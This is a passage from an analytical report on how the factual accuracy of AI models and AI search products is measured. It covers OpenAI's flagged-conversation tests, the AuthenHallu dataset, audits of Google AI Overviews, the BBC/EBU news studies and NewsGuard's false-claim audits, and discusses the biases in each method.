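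The GPT-6 Astra card also uses flagged conversations but changes the measures again. OpenAI reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both, especially at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. The card's discussion of these results doesn't give a claim-level rate, so readers can't compare Astra with GPT-5.5 on that measure.

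A sample of flagged conversations is biased toward errors that users noticed. Unnoticed errors, which do the most damage, enter the sample only if they occur in the same conversation as a more visible one.

The choice of conversations also favours the newer model, much as the choice of hard questions for *SimpleQA Verified* probably favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o. An earlier model failed on every conversation in the set, but some of those failures were due to chance, and the same model would get some of them right on a second attempt. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. If OpenAI compared the new model's answers with the faulty originals, the new model would look better even if it was no more accurate.

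One remedy is to have the old model answer the flagged prompts again and compare its new answers with the new model's. Whether this works depends on why the old model failed. The invented figures below are for two models that are each wrong on 10% of all prompts, so a fair comparison would show no difference between them. The test uses only prompts that the old model originally answered incorrectly.

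| Why the models fail | Old model, original answers | Old model, new answers | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, on any prompt | 100% wrong | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| The same prompts always defeat both | 100% wrong | 100% wrong | 100% wrong |
| Each has its own fixed gaps | 100% wrong | 100% wrong | 10% wrong |

If failures are due to chance, regenerating the old model's answers removes the bias completely. If some prompts are hard for every model, there is no bias to remove. But if the old model has fixed weaknesses that the new model mostly doesn't share, it will fail on the same prompts again, while the test will barely cover the new model's own weaknesses. The new model then seems to have eliminated 90% of the errors, when it has only replaced them with others that its users haven't flagged yet.

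Some real failures, though not all, must come from fixed gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model that never learned a fact will probably get it wrong every time, at least without web search. Regeneration therefore reduces the bias but is unlikely to remove it.

Taking the flagged prompts from a model outside the comparison would make the test fairer. Some of the prompts in the Astra test may have come from such a model, since OpenAI says only that users of "prior models" flagged them. Even if most came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol might still share more weaknesses with those models than Astra does. A stricter check would compare Sol and Astra on conversations that Astra's users flag. If Sol did better on those, the way the prompts were selected would explain much of the original result.

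The GPT-5.5 card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.4 answered the flagged prompts again, but it probably did. If OpenAI had reused the original responses, nearly all of them would have contained an error, and a 3% drop would mean that GPT-5.5 also made an error in almost every response. Even so, the remaining bias favours the newer model, so a 3% improvement is very weak evidence that GPT-5.5's responses were more reliable than GPT-5.4's.

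OpenAI recognises the same problem in another test in Astra's card. That test uses prompts designed to trick earlier models into giving unsafe answers, and OpenAI comments that those models' lower scores are to be expected. But its warning about the flagged conversations covers only the absolute error rates, not the possible bias in the comparison between models.

A model's regenerated replies can also score differently from its original ones, as OpenAI found in its tests for unsafe content and deception. The GPT-5.4 card describes how OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. For the next release, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from GPT-5.4's own traffic. The rates differed from those of the original replies, although the same model on the same kind of conversation should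 have scored the same. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that the original context is hard to reconstruct.

Removing personal details from the conversations may also cause errors. In the card's only test of invented facts on representative prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification process produces false alarms and may affect the two models differently, but it had not settled the question when it published the card.

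### AuthenHallu and the models of 2023

In all of these tests, OpenAI selected the prompts, ran the grader and reported on its own models. For an independent study, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a dataset called AuthenHallu from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. People checked and labelled the original answers rather than regenerated ones.

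From the collection, the researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They removed conversations that were toxic, duplicate or incomplete, or that had very short or very long questions. They grouped the remaining 48,000 or so by topic and excluded groups that were mainly about stories or computer code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. This left about 25,600 conversations. They then picked the most typical conversations from each group, in proportion to the group's size, for a total of 400 conversations and 800 question-answer pairs.

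Three annotators with computer science backgrounds independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and one of them labelled the other 200. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human labels are therefore not a firm standard either, which matters when judging a grader model that agrees with people only 75% of the time.

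Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. But their definition is broad and includes answers that conflict with the user's request. In one of their examples, the model was asked how to make amphetamine and described the drug instead. That reply doesn't answer the question, but it may contain nothing false. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflicted with the user's request, 9 contradicted themselves or the conversation, and 157 (19.6% of all answers) conflicted with known facts.

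The rates varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and numbers | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14% |

Each of the 24 topics has only about 33 answers on average, so a rate of 60% for one topic has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The broad pattern is still believable, because a greeting contains little that could be false. Ren and colleagues attribute the high rate for dates to poor reasoning about time, but the cause may be simpler. Typical words in that group include "today", "current" and "yesterday", and a model without a clock or web access can't know what day it is. A product that supplies the date would avoid many of these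 errors without a better model.

The overall rate also depends on the sample's mix of topics. The 31.4% would have been higher if the same models had received more arithmetic and fewer greetings. The same is true of rates measured on OpenAI's production prompts, whose mix of topics can change from one card to the next.

The biggest limitation is the age of the models. The 400 conversations come from 25 models, but nearly half involve Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and another 17% involve Koala-13B and Alpaca-13B, which are of similar size. Only 28 involve OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, including five with GPT-4. The 31.4% figure therefore mostly measures small models that few people would choose today. It doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots were wrong, even in 2023.

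AuthenHallu's 19.6% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses with a major error in OpenAI's August 2025 results, but this is a coincidence and is not evidence that error rates stayed the same in between. The two figures come from different questions, checkers and ways of counting. GPT-4o's figure excludes minor errors, and a grader with web access looked for the major ones. The answers in AuthenHallu average 134 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the annotators may have missed errors outside their own field.

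Ren and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the hallucinations the annotators had found. They gave six open models each question and answer without any way to look things up. Gemma-3-27B found the most, 72% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of the answers it flagged contained one. Combining the verdicts of several models did not beat the best single model, because they tended to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's grader can search the web and is probably a stronger model, so it should do better. But a grader that makes some of the same mistakes as the model it is checking will miss those errors, and the measured error rate will be too low.

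## Accuracy and source support in AI search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by its Gemini models, that appear above the ordinary search results with links to sources. In late 2025 and early 2026 Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them with SimpleQA's questions at the request of The New York Times. Few studies run a standard benchmark on a product as the public uses it. Oumi also did so twice, four months apart, so its results bear on the trend in errors as well as their level. The Times published the findings in April, in an article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

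### How Oumi ran the test

In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) describes the procedure on Oumi's behalf. Software typed SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google and took a screenshot of each summary. If no summary appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. A text-recognition model turned the screenshots into text. The software then followed each summary's links, most of which led to a particular passage on a web page, and collected those passages.

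Two models graded the summaries. GPT-5 compared each summary's answer with SimpleQA's reference answer. HallOumi++, which Oumi built to detect unsupported statements, checked every claim in the summary against the linked passages. Oumi staff then checked a small sample of verdicts by hand to estimate how often the graders were wrong.

The accuracy score covers only the fact the question asked for. In one case reported in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, a summary gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but gave the wrong date of death. If the question had asked only for his age, that summary would have counted as correct. The support score is stricter because it covers everything in the summary.

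### Accuracy rose and support fell

In October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, 85% of summaries gave the correct answer. In February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3, 91% did. The error rate fell from 15% to 9%, a relative drop of 40%.

This is close to the model's progress without search. According to the Times article, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's tests when it worked alone. If that figure comes from *SimpleQA Verified*, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44% wrong, the error rate fell by 36% between the two models. The comparison is loose because Google was probably running a smaller version of Gemini 3 in search, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. But it gives no sign that accuracy improved more slowly in the product than on the benchmark, at least for questions of this kind.

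Support for the answers got worse. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers in October were not fully supported by their links, and 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these percentages come from only 158 questions, the ones that produced usable summaries in both months. They are also shares of all 158 summaries, not of the correct ones:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
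| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The share of correct answers without full source support rose from about 42% to 60%. Even with only 158 questions, a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The accuracy gain on the same questions was about eight more correct answers, which could be due to chance.

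The reason support fell is less clear. Webb suggests that newer models that reason before answering may hallucinate more. The summaries may have become longer, which would lower support because a summary is fully supported only if every claim in it is. If claims lack support independently and at a constant rate, length alone would explain the drop only if summaries had about 70% more claims in February. Google may also have changed how it picks the passages it links to.

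For February alone, Oumi could assess 1,609 summaries. Of these, 91% were correct, and the linked passages fully supported 43% of the correct ones, so only 39% of all summaries were both correct and fully supported. The summaries contained about three claims each, and the linked passages supported 67% of all claims and 68% of those in correct summaries. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 32% of correct summaries would have been fully supported. The actual share was higher because unsupported claims cluster in the same summaries.

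Even if an answer is correct, a user who opens the link and finds no support for it has to search again or take the answer on trust. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Missing support is also a weak sign that the answer is wrong. In Oumi's February data, 94% of supported claims were in summaries that answered the question correctly, as were 88% of unsupported claims.

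An AI search summary can match its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and put himself at the top of its rankings. A day later, Google repeated the post's false claims, listing him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and citing his victory.

In other cases the summary contradicted a correct source. For a question about when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's summary linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but included the false claim that there was no record of his induction. A user could have caught the error by opening the link, but Pew Research Center (2025) found that people rarely do so.

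### Google's objections and the study's weaknesses

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and its questions are unlike real searches. In another statement, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), the company objected to using one AI to grade another.

Wrong reference answers do affect the measured error rate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. If Google's summaries were marked wrong on all of them, those questions would account for a third of the 9% error rate. The same faults were present in October, so on that assumption the true error rate would have fallen from 12% to 6%, a larger relative improvement than Oumi reported.

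Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's corrected version, differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference is small for a model that fails on a quarter of the questions, but it equals a third of the errors of a product that fails on 9%, so the defence is weaker than it appears. The objection applies less to the support results, because HallOumi++ compares claims with the linked passages, not with the reference answers.

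It is harder to say whether the choice of questions makes the results look better or worse. SimpleQA filters out easy questions, which should make the remaining ones harder than average, but questions with a single published answer may be easier than average for a product that can search. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid". He also defended Oumi's use of the public search page for testing, since Google gives researchers no more controlled form of access.

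Oumi defends the use of AI graders by saying that people can measure a grader's error rate and allow for it. That is right in principle, but the hand check Webb describes for HallOumi covered 25 accurate summaries, or about 75 claims at three per summary. It found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This sample is too small to rule out an error rate two or three times as high.

Webb concedes two other weaknesses. First, Oumi doesn't know what text Google gives to Gemini. The model may read whole pages, or pages it never cites, so a claim missing from the linked passage isn't necessarily invented. Second, a user who follows the link can read the rest of the page and may find the support there.

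Oumi also analysed only summaries whose links all led to specific passages that its software could find. It therefore dropped more than 60% of the SimpleQA questions, and the summaries it kept may not be typical. Google can give different answers to the same question seconds apart, so repeating the study would not reproduce every result.

Oumi has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells tools for building specialised AI models. Webb promotes them in an account of the study, using hallucination detection to showcase them. Oumi hasn't released HallOumi++, so outsiders can't rerun the grading. Google has an interest too, and David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

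The study also lacks a baseline. As The Decoder notes, Oumi didn't test whether people would have got better answers from the ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

### Two university audits of the same product

University researchers have since measured how well sources support Google's summaries, using different questions and graders. In spring 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending Google searches over 40 days, about half of them on sport. A grader model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. In September, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and used the public version of Oumi's HallOumi to check the statements that had citations.

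| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Text checked | Linked passages | All pages the summary cites | Pages cited for the statement |
| Claims supported | 67% | 89% | 47% (57% after correction) |
| Fully supported summaries | 39% (and correct) | 42% | not reported |

Oumi's rate of unsupported claims is three times that of Xu and colleagues, but the two studies found almost the same share of fully supported summaries. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per summary, compared with three in Oumi's study, so each of their summaries had many more chances to contain an unsupported claim.

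Most of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found, 7.0% of all claims, stated something that none of the cited pages mentioned. Another 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page. For example, one summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

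The 11% total is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts, which made up 14% of the citations, and some weather pages had changed by the time they checked them. If the missing posts supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5%.

The health results are much worse, partly because the grader was too strict. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 statements by hand and judged 67 supported, while HallOumi labeled only 54 as supported. Correcting for this raises their estimate of the overall share of supported statements from 47% to 57%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If HallOumi++ is also too strict, Oumi's support figures are too low, but equal strictness in both months wouldn't explain the drop in support between them.

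Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap as well. On trending health searches, Xu and colleagues found that 95% of claims had support, the highest of any topic. The HealthBench questions are often long and ask for advice, and support was lower for the more complex ones. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The graders and the evidence they used also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the questions.

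Agnoli and colleagues also used a grader model to score the summaries against criteria written by doctors. They found no relationship between how well a summary's statements were supported and how accurate or complete it was. Summaries that cited nothing did as well as those with citations. Gemini may be answering mostly from what it learned in training, or Google may be attaching sources after the answer is written. The study couldn't distinguish these explanations, but in either case the links don't show where the answer came from.

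### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most repeated figure from the Times article is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. It comes from multiplying Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, by the 9% error rate, which gives roughly 51 million. This assumes that every search produces a summary.

Estimates of the share of Google searches that show an AI summary vary widely. In March 2025, 18% of about 69,000 searches in Pew's browsing data showed one, according to Techmeme's *Survey of 900 US Google users*. Xu and colleagues got a summary for 14% of their trending searches but for 65% of those phrased as questions. In July 2026, the analytics firm Similarweb put the share at 43% and its competitor Semrush put it at 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

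| Searches that show a summary | Wrong answers an hour, at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% (the Times calculation) | 51 million |
| 48% (Semrush) | 25 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 22 million |
| 18% (Pew) | 9 million |
| 14% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

"Tens of millions" therefore holds only for the two highest estimates, and only if summaries are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, which nobody has measured. If the real error rate were 3%, there would be about 8 million wrong answers an hour even with the Semrush share. Millions an hour is a reasonable guess. If the number of searches stayed constant, a rise in the share with summaries from 18% to 43% would increase the number of wrong answers despite the fall in the error rate from 15% to 9%.

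### Other answer engines and deep-research tools

Google's summaries are one kind of answer engine, a product that searches the web and writes an answer with links. In an earlier test, in February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined eight others. It took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The center used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

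CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free versions but also got more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

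Many of the links were also useless; for Grok 3, 154 of 200 led to error pages. Even a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

The drop from 60% wrong in this test to 9% in Oumi's does not measure progress. In this test, the tools had to find the source of an exact piece of text, a task that conventional search engines do well and that CJR acknowledges may not reflect typical use. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, so the right response was sometimes to abstain. The researchers ran each query once, on products that have since changed a lot. The results are more useful as evidence that the tools of early 2025 guessed when they should have abstained than as an estimate of how often they misled ordinary users.

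Deep-research tools, which read many web pages and write long reports with citations, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the facts were accurate. The models did worst on factual accuracy, which fell further when they searched more. Their scores for working and relevant links stayed about the same, so a reader who only checks that the links open and look relevant would miss the decline.

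Scores for these tools also depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On the first, which uses doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the second, whose tasks come from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The second benchmark's lower scores may reflect harder tasks, but its scoring guides also deduct points for errors, so its percentages are not shares of citations.

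According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, no current benchmark checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source. A report that accurately cited Germain's post about the hot-dog championship would pass a test of whether its links worked and the linked pages supported its claims.

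## AI assistants' answers to news questions

Each week, 10% of people now get news from AI chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Public broadcasters have asked journalists to check AI answers about the news, whereas software did most of the checking in the studies of Google's summaries.

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and told them to use BBC News as a source where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject rated the answers, as Press Gazette describes. The BBC published the results in February 2025, and Advanced Television's *Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025) summarizes them. The journalists found a significant issue in 51% of answers. They also found that 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, and that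 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

The BBC then ran a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It covered the same four assistants and involved 22 broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind.

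### What the journalists counted

The broadcasters all used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The BBC and EBU took these from their audiences' searches and chose the ones that the most broadcasters had covered. Each broadcaster prefixed the questions with a request that the assistant use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. They used the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the results are for models that are now well out of date.

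271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to local questions, without knowing which assistant had written each one. The headline figures cover only the core questions. For each criterion, a journalist could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria had a similar threshold.

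These real answers show what each criterion covers:

- Accuracy: in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope. He had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.
- Direct quotes: Perplexity quoted a British union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts".
- Sourcing: Gemini explained the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC.
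- Opinion and fact: Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a politician, who was giving his own view.
- Editorialisation, which includes crediting opinions to a broadcaster that did not express them: Gemini reported that, according to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. An economist had said this, not VRT.
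- Context: asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. It left out the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

### Why 45% is not a factual error rate

Only the first two of these criteria concern accuracy. The table shows how often journalists found a significant issue of each type. The EBU published the figures in the first two rows, and most of the others are calculated from the counts in its appendix.

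| Significant issue | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes, in answers that had any | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The 45% counts every answer with at least one significant issue of any type, and more than half of those answers had no significant inaccuracy. An answer that correctly says Turkey is not in the EU, without a link, would be marked correct on SimpleQA but have a significant sourcing issue under the EBU's rules. Gemini gave no source when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked it whether Turkey is in the EU, and said the fact was too widely known to need one.

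Gemini accounts for 57% of significant sourcing issues. Without it, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%. 54% of Gemini's answers included incorrect or unverifiable claims about their sources, often naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have caused part of this problem, because the EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the prefix, which asked for that broadcaster's reporting. Few ordinary users add such an instruction. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link to any source, which is a problem whatever the prompt.

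The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, a figure closer to what a benchmark measures than the overall rate of problems. It covers errors in both facts and quotes, and the rate for facts alone is 17%. Gemini performed worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors.

Even the 17% includes misreported sources as well as false statements about the world, because the definition of accuracy in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) covers both. In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Other errors came from accurately repeating an outdated source. Copilot, citing a 2023 article, told CBC that NATO had 30 members when it had 32.

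The 17% figure also excludes minor errors. Journalists found minor inaccuracies in another 31% of answers and rated only half of all answers completely accurate. For a benchmark that fails a response for any false claim, a figure closer to 48% is therefore a better comparison.

OpenAI's tests on ordinary ChatGPT prompts can be compared fairly closely with the EBU study, because they count responses with a major error. With browsing on, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses had one. In the EBU study, 20% of answers from ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o, had a significant factual inaccuracy. The near-exact match is partly luck, because the questions and the checkers were different. But if OpenAI's tests badly understated how often ChatGPT was wrong, the journalists in the EBU study should have found a much higher rate than OpenAI did.

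### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its own results give some idea of the trend.

| BBC results | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |
| ChatGPT version | Enterprise, GPT-4o | Free, GPT-4o |
| Copilot version | Pro | Free |
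| Gemini version | Standard | Free, 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity version | Pro | Free |

Significant issues fell by 27% in relative terms within about six months, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Inaccuracy fell by 19%, or six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of that drop came from Gemini, whose rate of significant inaccuracy fell from 46% to 25%. That alone would lower the average across the four assistants by about five points. Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

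The BBC normally blocks these companies from its website but lifted the block for both rounds. BBC journalists rated the answers each time.

The questions changed in the second round and probably became easier. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which the assistants handle badly. Across all the broadcasters, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

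The change of product versions probably made the measured improvement smaller, because the first round used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which tend to be weaker. ChatGPT is the most useful case because it ran on GPT-4o both times. If the new questions had been much easier, its accuracy should have improved, unless the move to the free version cancelled out the gain. The 27% estimate of the improvement could therefore be too high or too low, but the assistants probably did improve.

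The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round appears to have come out by October 2026, so the trend is based on two measurements, both of which predate the current models.

### The Polish replication

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that studies press readership, presented a smaller version of the EBU's study in January 2026. It put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), an article written on the company's behalf, compares the results with the EBU's. PBC found a significant issue in 46% of answers (the EBU found 45%), serious sourcing problems in 27% (31%) and serious inaccuracy in 19% (20%).

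The agreement is weaker than it looks. For Gemini's sourcing, Markowska's table lists "no sources" instead of a percentage, and the 27% is an average of ChatGPT's 38% and Perplexity's 17%. The EBU counted any answer without a direct source as having a significant issue. If Gemini gave no sources at all, all 60 of its answers would have had a significant issue under that rule, but PBC lists only 57% of them as having one. Counting all 60 would raise PBC's overall figure from 46% to about 60%.

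The assistants also differed more in accuracy than in the EBU's test. PBC found serious inaccuracies in 32% of ChatGPT's answers and 8% of Perplexity's, while the EBU's combined figures for the four assistants ranged from 18% to 22%. PBC's choice of subjects may be one reason, since it included advice from women's magazines and specialist titles on health, building and gardening. The share of answers with a significant issue rose from 33% on national news to 67% on material from luxury women's magazines. These subject figures are rough because the 180 answers were split four ways. The replication is decent evidence that serious errors were also common in Polish, but it can't show whether the assistants had improved since the EBU's test.

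### NewsGuard's tests of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots repeatedly since 2024 to test whether they repeat false claims that are already circulating. Its researchers take ten such claims and write three prompts for each (Euronews, 2025): a neutral question about the claim, a leading question worded as if the claim were true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing ten chatbots produces 300 responses.

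The NewsGuard report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The last three rows below are calculated from its figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| Debunked minus repeated | 33 points | 30 points |

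The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so they repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods but also debunked more of them. NewsGuard notes that its broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the answers the chatbots gave, the share repeating the false claim rose by about a third. A scoring rule like AA-Omniscience's, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, would show hardly any change. If a false answer does more harm than a refusal, the chatbots got worse.

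NewsGuard blames the errors on web search. Chatbots that had once cited the cut-off date of their training data could now look up the news, and they treated unreliable sites, some of them seeded by Russian disinformation networks, as credible. This explanation is plausible, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers also made chatbots more willing to answer in the same year. The audits can't separate the two causes. Fewer refusals don't always bring more errors, however. Between the BBC's two rounds, refusals fell from 13 to one, and Gemini, which had made 12 of the original 13, improved most in accuracy.

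Single audits are also a poor guide to the trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims only 20% of the time in July 2025, one month before the 35% result. The broader failure rate was 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August. The models can't have changed that much from month to month. With only ten claims in each audit, one or two that are unusually hard to debunk can move the result by several points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, which is between the July and August results and so doesn't show a clear trend. NewsGuard ran another audit in May 2026 but gives the rate only in a report that readers must request.

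### Are such prompts a fair test?

One objection to these audits is that a third of the prompts are malicious attempts to make the chatbot fail. Those prompts alone could in principle account for a rate of 28% or even 33%. The rate for someone asking in good faith might be far lower.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. The test used neutral and leading questions but no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed about a quarter of the time, though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and raised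 doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use, which is a fair point about how often users meet these errors. But people can ask leading questions in good faith. Someone who believes a false story would naturally ask why the event happened.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which Oumi's study of Google's summaries did not do. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, because one good link among several bad ones is enough to pass. Even so, the chatbots let the false story go unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories.

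The accuracy of AI assistants' answers may depend heavily on what reliable material is online. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Fact-checking articles can help once they enter a model's training data, but not always immediately. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about those claims.

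NewsGuard tests only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, even with gentler prompts. In August 2025, Gemini repeated 17% of the claims, the second-lowest share among the ten chatbots, according to The Decoder. But in the EBU study, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Perplexity, by contrast, had the fewest significant issues in the EBU study but repeated almost half of NewsGuard's false claims.

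### Who chose the questions and judged the answers

In all of these studies, researchers chose the questions. The EBU's questions came from real searches, which makes them more natural than NewsGuard's, but people may ask a chatbot different questions than they type into a search engine. The broadcasters also started a new chat for each question, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

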